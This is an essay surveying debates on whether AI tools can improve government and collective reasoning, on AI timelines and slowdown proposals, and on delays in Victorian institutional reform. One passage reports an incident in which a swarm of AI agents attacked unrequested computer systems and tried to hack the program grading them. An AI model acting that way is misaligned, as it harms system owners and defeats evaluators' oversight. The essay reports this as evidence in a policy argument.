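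Borretti compares all this to Liebig's law of the minimum, which says that the scarcest nutrient limits a plant's growth. A reader's comment beneath an essay by Forethought proposes a different relationship. It treats good collective understanding as something like a product of how far people try to see clearly and how well they are able to. Let M be motivation and A be ability with whatever tools are available, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The two views of understanding, E, are then

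E = min(M, A) for Borretti, and E = M × A for the commenter.

Suppose motivation (M) is 0.3 and a tool raises A from 0.4 to 0.8. If E is the product of M and A, it doubles from 0.12 to 0.24. If E is the smaller of the two, it stays at 0.3, because motivation was already the limit. Borretti's own history, in which gains came and then stopped, looks more like the second case. But one person's medical history is weak evidence about other people, and even in the second case, the tool would raise E from 0.4 to 0.8 for a highly motivated person with M at 0.9.

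Borretti expects intelligent, educated and motivated people to gain most from AI, and concludes that education is becoming more valuable. How much his argument matters to a society depends on whose thinking has to improve. Forethought leaves open whether a good outcome requires better reasoning from everyone or only from the clearest thinkers. The limits Borretti describes matter a great deal if millions of voters must understand a dangerous technology, but less if a few hundred well-informed and determined people could work out how to manage it.

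There are two further replies. First, most of Borretti's examples come from private life, such as note-taking, tutoring and personal habits, whereas an official with 700,000 public comments to process has a serious context of use. Second, motivation depends partly on circumstances. According to the same reader's comment, when people feel threatened, or when the truth is too hard to establish to be worth the effort, they stop trying to see things accurately and fall back on beliefs that keep them in good standing with their allies. Easy, reliable checking would make accuracy more worth the effort, while a flood of convincing fakes would make it less so. Tools may therefore change how much willpower clear thinking takes, even if they cannot give anyone willpower.

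### What officials want

Even an able, motivated official with a working tool may want something other than to serve the public. Broughel argues that Caputo has modelled the government's production function, which describes how much an agency can produce with given staff and tools, but left out the objective functions, which describe what the people inside it are trying to get. He objects that AI may increase what an agency can produce without changing its people's goals, leading to a more active government that is no more effective.

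Economists disagree about what officials want. William Niskanen suggested that they want large budgets. In his model, only the agency knows what its work costs, so it can exaggerate the cost of doing less and trick the legislature into paying for more. Friedman, in *Contra Niskanen*, objects that a large budget does little for an official if all of it is already committed. He imagines one official who controls ten million dollars but must spend 9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms, and another who controls one million and has no duties. Most people would rather be the second. Friedman concludes that officials want a surplus, which is the difference between the agency's budget and the lowest possible cost of doing its work.

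An agency with ten million dollars can process 100,000 claims at 100 dollars each. If an AI tool halved the cost of a claim, officials who cared most about claimants would process 200,000. Officials in Niskanen's theory would find enough extra work, useful or not, to justify the full budget. Those in Friedman's would process the same 100,000 claims for five million dollars and spend the rest on an easier life. A test of how well the tool processes claims would give the same score in all three cases. Friedman admits that the hard part would be finding evidence to distinguish his theory from Niskanen's, and both theories leave out officials who take pride in the work.

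Broughel's second worry is about honesty. Caputo thinks AI can help outsiders understand an agency's reasoning. Broughel replies that this assumes the reasons an agency displays are the reasons it used. He thinks that most of what the public sees is a formality and that agencies mostly settle things elsewhere. Language models are very good at producing the long justifications that American agencies must publish with new rules, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* points out. An agency that had already made up its mind could therefore use one to write a better cover story. (Broughel also expects cheap AI-written comments from the public to make the process less informative.)

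Broughel probably goes too far in treating the public process as a formality. He himself reports that when the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 52 program offices, almost all said public comments had led to some substantive change in their final rules. But offices have a reason to describe themselves as responsive, and a substantive change may still be small.

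Caputo answers that Congress, the courts and the public can check agencies with the same tools. He argues that officials who expected such checks would have an incentive to use AI well. Niskanen's and Friedman's models strengthen this answer, because in both the official's advantage comes from knowing costs that the legislature does not know. A congressional committee that could work out what a claim costs to process would remove much of that advantage.

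AI is less useful when the stated reasons for a decision are false. Caputo argues that accountability requires outsiders to understand the evidence, assumptions and trade-offs behind a decision, and who is responsible for it, but he does not claim that this understanding is enough. An AI that reads an agency's published record can find contradictions in the stated reasons, but false reasons can be consistent. Sometimes officials' own use of AI reveals their motives. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes a case in which officials' exchanges with ChatGPT showed a court their real motive for cancelling grants. Officials who have read about that case will presumably be more careful about what they type into a chatbot.

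The overseers also have their own aims. AEI's *Rituals over Results* cites Paul Sabin's history of public-interest law in the early 1970s, which reports that the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund claimed 77 legal accomplishments between 1971 and 1973. About 70 were attempts to block government actions or intervene in proceedings over regulations and permits. Many of those challenges may have been justified, but a tool that makes challenges cheaper to bring also helps the unjustified ones.

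Information also does not lead to consequences by itself. In Accountability Research Center's *Openwashing by Architecture*, a scholar who had hoped AI would make the state readable to citizens recalls arguing in 2013 that publishing machine-readable government data was at best a quarter of what accountability needs. Even a tool that exposes corrupt officials may not survive their objections, as the fate of China's Zero Trust system suggests.

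The disagreement between Broughel and Caputo is fairly narrow. Broughel wants institutional reforms that hold agencies to account for results, and Caputo accepts that legal reform is probably necessary and that better use of AI is an open question. They differ on whether the tools would create some of the pressure for reform. A legislature could test this by giving its staff tools for examining some agencies and not others, then seeing whether the agencies' decisions change or only their explanations.

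### Aims that conflict

Even honest officials with good incentives would face aims that conflict. *Government is a messy job* (Monge, 2026) accepts that governments are information-processing machines, but points out that they also settle conflicting interests, make value judgments, build trust and answer for their decisions. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) gives an example from the social scientist Herbert Simon. The Work Projects Administration, an American relief agency of the 1930s, was supposed to stimulate the economy and give the unemployed immediate help, but these aims often called for different projects.

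Suppose one plan helps 100,000 families now and adds 1 billion dollars to national output next year, while another helps 60,000 families and adds 3 billion. The first helps 40,000 more families and costs 2 billion in lost output, which is 50,000 dollars per family. It is the better plan if immediate help to one family is worth more than that, and the worse one if it is worth less. A computer can calculate the 50,000 dollars, but it can't find in the data what immediate help is worth. In technical terms, an optimiser that is to maximise

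w × (families helped) + (1 − w) × (output added)

needs somebody to choose the weight w first. Farrell and Shalizi quote the computer scientist Ben Recht, who says that "you can't optimize a trade-off".

This argument would apply equally to a far more capable model. A language model will readily recommend a plan, but the weight then comes from its training or the wording of the question, and nobody has taken responsibility for the choice. Tools could still help. Officials often choose such weights without noticing, and a tool that showed them they were valuing a family's relief at 50,000 dollars would give everyone something definite to argue about. Most disputes about values also contain disputes about facts, such as how many families a plan would reach. A tool that settled the facts would leave a smaller disagreement, although some people may find that they disagree more deeply than they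 had thought.

### Institutions as relations among people

Farrell, a political scientist, and Shalizi, a statistician, think much of the discussion starts from a wrong picture of government, in which leaders give orders and layers of slow, self-interested staff distort them. If that picture were right, advanced AI should fix the problem by carrying out the orders quickly and exactly. Farrell and Shalizi find a careful version of this picture in Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), who consider whether artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across all domains) could lift the limits on human attention that make bureaucracies slow. Bullock and colleagues also warn that such AI could push a society towards a despotic state, or towards one so weak that private groups with better AI ignore it.

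Farrell and Shalizi build their alternative on two twentieth-century thinkers. Simon argued that the world is too complex for people's limited minds. They cannot find the best option, so they look for one that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Organisations help by dividing a problem among many people and directing each person's attention to a manageable part. But the division is never clean. Officials at every level keep running into conflicts among the organisation's aims, and revise both the aims and the methods as they go.

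The political scientist Charles Lindblom, who studied how those revisions fit together, argued that coordination from the centre is only the small, visible part of the whole. Much of the rest comes from mutual adjustment, as people change their plans in response to one another without an order from above. A roads department might delay its works by a week because the bus operator has rung to complain about a diversion. No leader ordered that delay, so a system that carried out leaders' instructions perfectly would never produce it.

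Farrell and Shalizi call bureaucracies, markets and democracy social technologies, meaning systematic ways of reorganising relations among people. They agree that these institutions process information, but think they do so by coarse-graining, which means replacing something complicated with a simplified description that drops most of the detail. *The Poetics of Bureaucracy* explains that physicists do the same when they describe a gas by general laws and ignore its atoms. In a society, however, people gain or lose depending on what is left out.

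One example, from the historian William Cronon, is the grain trade of nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect each load. This made a national market possible, and every honest trader benefited. But the owners of the grain elevators, who bought from farmers, learned to mix good grain with poor so that the mixture barely qualified for the higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how, because the system looked purely technical.

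Language models also compress information, and Farrell and Shalizi expect them to help and harm in comparable ways. They think models will be very useful for translating between the jargons of different offices. The US armed services use such different vocabularies that the Department of Defense runs a programme to standardise terms. Yet some of those differences reflect how each service works, and a smooth translation may hide them until an operation goes wrong. Models could also combine papers in a Nebraska field office with statistics from Florida and records in Washington, which big organisations have rarely managed. But officials who know that their superiors read AI-written summaries will write their documents to influence the summary, much as Chinese provincial officials have manipulated economic statistics when promotions depended on them.

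Better models could weaken one of their objections, which is about performance. Developers train models to do well on average, so the models can be worst at rare cases and give no sign of it. An official who meets an unusual case can use it to rethink the rule, whereas an automated system may confidently apply the existing rule. The points about mutual adjustment and conflicting aims should still hold if models improve, because they concern what people have to settle with one another.

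Others go further and argue that AI damages institutions even when it works as intended. *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (Hendrix, 2026) presents the view of law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey that the design of AI systems is fundamentally incompatible with institutions such as the rule of law, universities and a free press. They think AI wears away the expertise, decision-making structures and human connection that make people accept an institution's authority. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, accept that responsibility can vanish when AI enters a bureaucracy, an effect they call an ethics sink, but trace it to choices in the design of both the technology and the organisation. If they are right, different choices could prevent this harm.

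Much also depends on whether AI assists officials or replaces them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that American presidents, like other rulers, need their staff's cooperation. Soldiers and civil servants have values, a duty to the law and a fear of prosecution, and an AI built for perfect obedience would have none of these. A clerk who uses a language model to summarise files keeps all of them. The argument is therefore strong against automating the state but much weaker against giving officials AI tools. If institutions consist of relations among people, a tool that helps two departments understand each other improves the institution directly.

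### How the same tools could make thinking worse

These are mostly arguments that tools will help less than optimists hope. Forethought, whose proposed tools make up much of the optimists' case, also lists ways AI could make people's thinking worse. Its paper *AI for Epistemics: The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* separates unintended harms from deliberate ones.

AI could cause several unintended harms. The world may change faster than even people with the best tools can follow. AI can produce many plausible errors on subjects that are hard to check, and realistic fake video and audio can make people doubt genuine evidence. Catchy ideas may spread more quickly and crowd out true ones. Crises and fear may cloud people's thinking, and people who hand their reasoning to AI may lose the ability to reason critically. Some people may end up in bubbles where everything they learn comes through their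 own AI system.

The deliberate harms include propaganda tailored to each person, and slightly biased models that influence users over many hours of conversation. Somebody with something to hide could bury it in technicalities, or publish so many readable reports that nobody finds the important one. Governments could use AI to monitor private communications and punish unwelcome opinions. Forethought adds that much of this harm could happen without anyone intending it. For example, a company that trains its AI on a signal tied to profit might bias what millions of people believe.

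Forethought's larger claim is that both improvement and decline may reinforce themselves. People with good information and tools are better at recognising which tools to trust, so they choose better ones next time. People with bad information choose worse ones, and AI-written errors also enter the training data of later models. In the past, decline was slowed because spreading confusion took many willing helpers and people had time to adapt to each new trick. AI could do the helpers' work and leave people less time to adapt. Forethought thinks either outcome is possible, but concedes that the process may favour very bad outcomes over very good ones. Its evidence is historical comparisons, to the Scientific Revolution for improvement and to cults that cut members off from their families for decline. These comparisons make the feedback plausible but don't show how strong it would be with AI.

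### What would have to be added

Very few of these writers deny that tools can help. Thamus comes close, since he thinks writing will weaken people's memory and give them only the appearance of wisdom. So do Hartzog and Silbey, who think that AI harms civic institutions by design. The others say that tools are not enough. Aristotle's argument is compatible with a tool improving conduct, and Borretti says that his lists and timers helped. Broughel expects more capable agencies, and Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to solve some problems, worsen others and create new ones. The Niskanen Center's *AI in government from tools to transformation* says that the benefits will depend less on particular tools than on incentives, governance and the capacity of organisations.

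The objection that tools are not enough on their own can still be serious when the question is about speed. Each argument names something the tool needs, such as experience, education, legal reform or political bargaining, and most of these are slow. The American railway commission waited almost twenty years for clear power to set rates. If AI tools also depend on such slow changes, they will improve wisdom and institutions only as fast as those changes happen.

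## The views that turn on timing

The American railway commission waited nineteen years for legal power. A delay that long would matter little if the danger were thirty years away, but a great deal if it were three. Some writers therefore think that when help arrives matters more than how good the tools are. One group expects help to come too late, another thinks technology spreads slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and a third wants to slow the technology down.

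A hypothetical timetable illustrates their disagreement. Suppose a danger arrives in month 24. A tool that protects against it becomes possible in month 20, but institutions take 12 months to adopt it. They start using it in month 32, which is 8 months too late, however good the tool is.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will probably drive a century of technical progress in less than a decade. Global research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimate that the total thinking AI systems do grows more than 500 times faster than total human thinking. Once AI systems do about as much thinking as people, total research effort will start to grow far faster than it ever has, and technical progress will speed up with it.

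"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" includes a thought experiment in which the events of 1925 to 2025 happen in the ten years after 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

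If people sped up as well, the same events would happen sooner. But people still have to read, argue and sleep. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the result to living through the century's changes while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Official calendars are rigid too. A key American meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

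If technology in the timetable moves twice as fast, the tool becomes possible in month 10 and the danger arrives in month 12. Adoption still takes 12 months, so the protection is 10 months late instead of 8. At ten times the speed it is 11.6 months late, almost the full adoption lag. Progress would also be uneven. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to be fastest in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and slower where researchers need long experiments, as in drug development. A new cyberattack may need only computing, so it could be developed sooner than a new medicine that needs trials.

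The International AI Safety Report 2026 contrasts models that improve monthly with laws that take years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. AI models, by contrast, went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years.

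Some people who worry about AI risk conclude that better institutions are not a practical route to safety. They find it hard to imagine large institutions changing in less than about three years, even with AI's help. If the necessary tools appear less than three years before AI becomes dangerous, the change will come too late. That interval may well be short, because an AI that could transform a government's planning would have to be very good at planning, which is much of what would make it dangerous. One reckless developer might also cause a disaster however well everyone else reasoned.

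The three-year figure is a guess, and it fits reforming a whole government better than one office adopting one tool. The argument also counts from the arrival of very powerful tools, but institutions could start now with weaker ones, as MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend. They argue that people can't leave every problem to a future superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans), because some dangers will arrive before it does and some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. They want governments to remove rules that make advanced AI needlessly hard to use, and people to build and test decision-making tools before the fast period begins.

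### Forecasts from late 2026

Whether there is time for this depends on when the fast period begins, and forecasters disagree widely. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, from November, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

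AI's progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. In 2024 AI models could solve almost no problems in a high-school competition, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in the subject, in 88 hours. AI is still better at answering well-defined questions than at inventing new theories. Patel thinks this limitation will matter less in AI research, where a company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and can measure the result.

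Some direct evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and spent three months inside Anthropic. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports sceptics' complaints that Anthropic redacted much of the data and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster than its capabilities. METR did rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration.

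An acceleration can also fade. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, because each gain in capability takes more research than the last. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also find diminishing returns to research spending. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

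Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) brings together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They disagree mainly about whether AI could speed up AI research enormously without more computing power. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) summarises an even more alarming forecast by Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher.

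| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows down |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Above 50% before 2029 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
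| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Erdil's median of 2040 would leave time for several three-year reforms in a row, but even a reform begun in December 2026 would not finish until the end of 2029. If expert-beating AI is the danger, that reform has at least a 20 per cent chance of finishing too late on Erdil's figures, and a more than even chance on Kokotajlo's. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their difference was not huge and that people need a serious plan either way.

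Patel's reasoning implies that if AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, it will probably become excellent at hacking and AI research before it becomes good at advising people whose values conflict. This would speed up the dangerous abilities by more months than the tools meant to make people wiser. AI forecasters and fact-checkers should be affected less than AI moral advisers.

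The same unevenness makes others doubt that the world will change soon. Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* argues that AI has gained little traction in most jobs outside mathematics and coding, and that large gains in those two fields might not change society much in the near term.

### Technology that spreads slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this doubt into a general theory in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word does not mean unimportant. They reject the view, common among both enthusiasts and pessimists, that AI is something like a separate species.

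Their theory separates several stages that people often treat as one. In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes new methods, such as language models, from products, such as an AI code editor. Early adoption follows, when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and then adaptation, when people and organisations change how they work. There is a "big gap between models and products", and tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful. According to a legal scholar's review on Jotwell, they think the later stages move at the pace of messy human institutions, which buying more chips can't speed up.

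If a danger has to pass through the same stages before it does harm, institutions get extra time. Suppose the danger in the timetable becomes technically possible in month 24 but doesn't spread widely enough to do harm until month 36. A protection in use from month 32 is then 4 months early, even though nobody built or adopted it any faster. If the danger can do harm as soon as it exists, the protection is still 8 months late. Slow spread helps institutions only if the danger spreads at least as slowly as the protection, which is also delayed.

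Job losses and dependence on AI companions seem likely to grow with use, so the theory fits them well. It does not fit dangers that need only one laboratory or one attacker. Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but it required neither a product nor customers.

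Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) have since answered several criticisms in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they insist that normal does not mean predictable. AI companions and the harm that flattering chatbots do to some users surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not materialised. If that pattern continues, slow change gives institutions time but leaves them unsure what to prepare for. According to the Jotwell review, Narayanan and Kapoor think early laws against catastrophic AI harms would have the wrong targets. That is a good reason to avoid detailed rules for imagined products, but a weaker objection to general abilities, such as having officials who understand AI, which also help with surprises.

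In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Narayanan replied that handing a task to AI is several steps short of automating a whole process, and that even automating the whole process may not speed up progress. He pointed out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship only moderately faster and the benefits to users are unclear. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to specify, and he thinks this human bottleneck is good because it keeps people in control.

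Narayanan makes an exception for what he calls full recursive self-improvement, a closed loop in which AI builds its successors without people. He thinks it could upset the balance of control between people and AI, and that it is a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power. He therefore agrees with people who want to slow AI down that rules should prevent it, though he is much less worried that it is near.

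### Slowing the technology

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter about automated AI research (reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing such research, but they did not ask anyone to use those tools yet. They wrote that each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

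That September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI and because the swarm incident suggested what a more capable system might do. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the faults that matter now, but that today's models give researchers plenty to study, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

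In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Amodei instead outlines a law that would require companies to assess the risks of each new model, accept outside tests and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. It would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future models.

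Anthropic also acted alone, delaying pretraining, the first stage of training its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called this "substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company will also try a 14-day waiting period of its own.

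The AI Futures Project estimates that a six-week delay to training will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is delayed. The group expects waiting periods to have a larger effect, on the generous assumption that they apply to every small improvement in a model.

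| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period throughout the fast phase | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians of wide ranges from the group's own model, and the group wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. But the reason to expect little from the training delay does not depend on the model's details.

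Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is far shorter, so a slowdown that long would probably need an international agreement. The AI Futures Project's Plan A is a joint American and Chinese pause of a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the plan as a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed.

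ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the need for a treaty. It estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. If American companies released less, Chinese ones would have less to copy, so the United States might be able to slow down alone and still keep much of its lead. Christiano, however, thinks that if a company built a very powerful model and then held it back, there is a good chance that the model or the methods behind it would leak or be stolen.

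Even a slowdown confined to America needs someone to enforce it on the companies. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (80,000 Hours, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security, after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers later said they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A company that waits can lose customers and researchers to its rivals every week. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that the industry cannot be relied on to restrain itself, and notes that Amodei's concern did not lead Anthropic to delay its stock-market listing. Karpf also doubts that outside monitors can do what bank supervisors do, because serious government penalties back up the supervisors.

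Forethought points out that building a protective tool does not require rivals to agree. But a tool usually protects against one kind of danger, and only if somebody has foreseen it, whereas a slowdown also delays dangers that nobody has foreseen.

The two approaches can also support each other. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs, but they want the government to prepare for it. They would speed up technology for checking compliance with agreements and technology that helps society recover from disruption. If pacing became necessary, they would move resources from the riskiest AI research into making automation safer and spreading the benefits of existing AI. The tools for checking compliance would make a slowdown easier to agree on, and the slowdown would give the other tools time to be adopted.

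### Closing the eight-month gap

The original timetable allows a rough comparison of these remedies.

| Change | Tool possible | Tool in use | Danger arrives | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 20 | Month 32 | Month 24 | 8 months late |
| Build the tool 6 months sooner | Month 14 | Month 26 | Month 24 | 2 months late |
| Adopt it 3 months faster | Month 20 | Month 29 | Month 24 | 5 months late |
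| Do both | Month 14 | Month 23 | Month 24 | 1 month early |
| Delay the danger alone by 6 weeks | Month 20 | Month 32 | Month 25.5 | 6.5 months late |
| Delay the danger alone by 5 months | Month 20 | Month 32 | Month 29 | 3 months late |

Building the tool sooner or adopting it faster would not be enough alone, but doing both would put it in use a month before the danger arrives. Delaying the danger by six weeks would still leave a gap of 6.5 months between its arrival and the tool's use. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, Anthropic's delay to training would shorten the gap by only two or three days. The five-month delay in the last row is the group's highest estimate of the delay from a 60- to 90-day waiting period. Combined with faster adoption, it would bring the tool into use exactly when the danger arrives.

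The last two rows assume that a slowdown delays the danger but not the tool. This is reasonable for a tool that existing models can already support, and Forethought thinks several such tools remain unbuilt. It fails for a tool that needs the next model. Suppose a slowdown makes all AI progress take k times as long, so that the tool becomes possible in month 20k and the danger arrives in month 24k, while adoption still takes 12 months. The protection is then late by

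G = 20k + 12 − 24k = 12 − 4k

months. The gap closes only when k reaches 3, which means running AI progress at a third of its present speed. If institutions halved their adoption lag to 6 months, the gap would be 6 − 4k, and k would need to be only 1.5. A government that learned to adopt tools quickly could therefore manage with a much milder slowdown, and it would need less agreement from its rivals.

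## What the industrial revolution shows

Britain industrialised first, so its institutions had no foreign example to copy when children went to work in factories, towns outgrew their drains and steam boilers began to burst. Historians have dated these problems and their remedies closely enough to measure the delays between them, which lasted decades. If institutions always take that long, a tool that arrives a few months sooner will rarely matter. Much depends on whether better information would have shortened the delays.

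### Children in the mills

Children had worked on farms and in cottages for centuries. The economic historian Carolyn Tuttle dates their move into factories to the first rural textile mills, in 1769. The owners took orphans from workhouses and gave them food, clothes and a bed but no wages. In 1784 a fever broke out at a cotton mill belonging to Sir Robert Peel, father of the later prime minister, and in 1802 he persuaded Parliament to pass the first Factory Act. According to Education in the UK's *Factory Act 1802*, the Act required owners to limit apprentices' work to 12 hours a day, give each of them a new suit of clothes every year and whitewash the rooms twice a year.

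Parliament left enforcement to local magistrates, who were supposed to appoint visitors. According to Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts*, the magistrates gradually stopped appointing them, the visitors rarely reported, and more and more owners failed to register their mills. Peel was one of the few who still did. Further Acts in 1819 and 1831 set age and hour limits for cotton mills, but the 1831 Act again had no means of enforcement.

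The Act of 1833 banned factory work for children under nine and limited those between 9 and 13 to eight hours a day. It also created four paid inspectors who could impose penalties. UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act* gives the number of mills as 4,000, so each inspector had about a thousand. An inspector who visited one every working day would have needed more than three years to see them all. Many owners evaded the law. England did not begin national registration of births until 1837, so surgeons had to certify that a child looked old enough.

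Factory inspectors' returns, reported by Tuttle, put children under 13 at 13.4 per cent of the workforce in 1835 and 4.7 per cent in 1838, but the share gradually rose again to 10.4 per cent by 1869. *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) matched the records of two large cotton mills against the 1851 census and found that the census had missed a third of children's factory work. It concludes that the early Factory Acts did not reduce this work quickly or effectively. Other historians credit the eventual decline to higher family incomes and heavier machines. Compulsory schooling, which might have ended the practice, came only in 1876. The 1833 Act was therefore the first remedy with a visible effect, but it fell far short of ending child factory work.

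### Disease in the towns

Cholera killed about 30,000 people in Britain in 1831 and 1832. In 1842 Edwin Chadwick, a civil servant, published his report on the sanitary condition of the labouring population. Its best-known figures are the average ages at death of labourers and their families, which were 17 in Manchester and 38 in rural Rutland. The averages are so low because so many of the dead were infants, and they exaggerate the contrast because a growing town has proportionally more infants.

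Parliament passed the Public Health Act in 1848, as cholera approached again. A town could set up a board of health if a tenth of its ratepayers asked for one, and the government could impose a board where more than 23 people in every thousand died each year. Death registration, a new information tool, clearly helped. Nobody could have applied that threshold before officials began to register every death in 1837 and the statistician William Farr began to analyse the returns.

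The Act left out London, where a separate commission was flushing cesspools through the sewers into the Thames, from which several companies drew drinking water. Chadwick, like most doctors, believed that foul air spread disease, so polluting the river seemed justified if it cleared the smell from the houses. Cholera killed about 14,000 Londoners in 1848 and 1849.

During the next epidemic, in 1854, the physician John Snow used Farr's records of deaths and went door to door in south London to find out which of two water companies supplied each house. One company drew from the dirty part of the river and the other from upstream. Snow counted 315 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by the first company and 37 per 10,000 supplied by the second. This was about as good as evidence could be at the time, but an official committee still rejected his explanation.

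In the hot summer of 1858, the stench of the Thames reached the Houses of Parliament, and members took 18 days to pass the law needed to build new sewers for London. The system, designed by the engineer Joseph Bazalgette, opened in 1865. When cholera returned the following year, it killed mainly in the East End, which the new sewers did not yet fully serve. The sewers were the right remedy, even though most of the men who built them still believed that foul air caused the disease.

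### Boilers that burst

Boilers are a useful third case because the remedy was mostly private. Eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked at more than 10 pounds of pressure per square inch and seldom exploded. After 1800 engineers raised the pressure above 30, which saved money but strained the metal. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes attendants who put bricks on the safety valves to raise the pressure, and a boy of 12 in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers. Recorded deaths from explosions rose from 3 in the first decade of the century to 77 in the 1830s and 710 in the 1860s. Better recording explains some of the rise, but from about 1840 deaths grew faster than the power of the engines.

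Until the 1880s the only official inquiry into most boiler explosions was a coroner's inquest, held only if somebody had died. The jurors were seldom engineers and almost always decided that the death was accidental. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, records an explosion at Batley that killed 16 people. The owner had bought the boiler second-hand, used it for 25 years and placed a large stone on the safety valve, but the jury still found the deaths accidental. Members of Parliament protested, a scientific inquiry followed, and a court sent the owner to prison for 12 months for manslaughter.

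In 1855 the engineer Sir William Fairbairn founded an association in Manchester whose inspectors examined members' boilers for 30 shillings a year each. One of his aims was to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". Only 271 of the 635 steam users he invited joined at first. By 1870, independent inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 of at least 100,000 boilers in the country. An inspector who found a dangerous boiler could only refuse to renew its insurance, and some owners kept using such boilers anyway.

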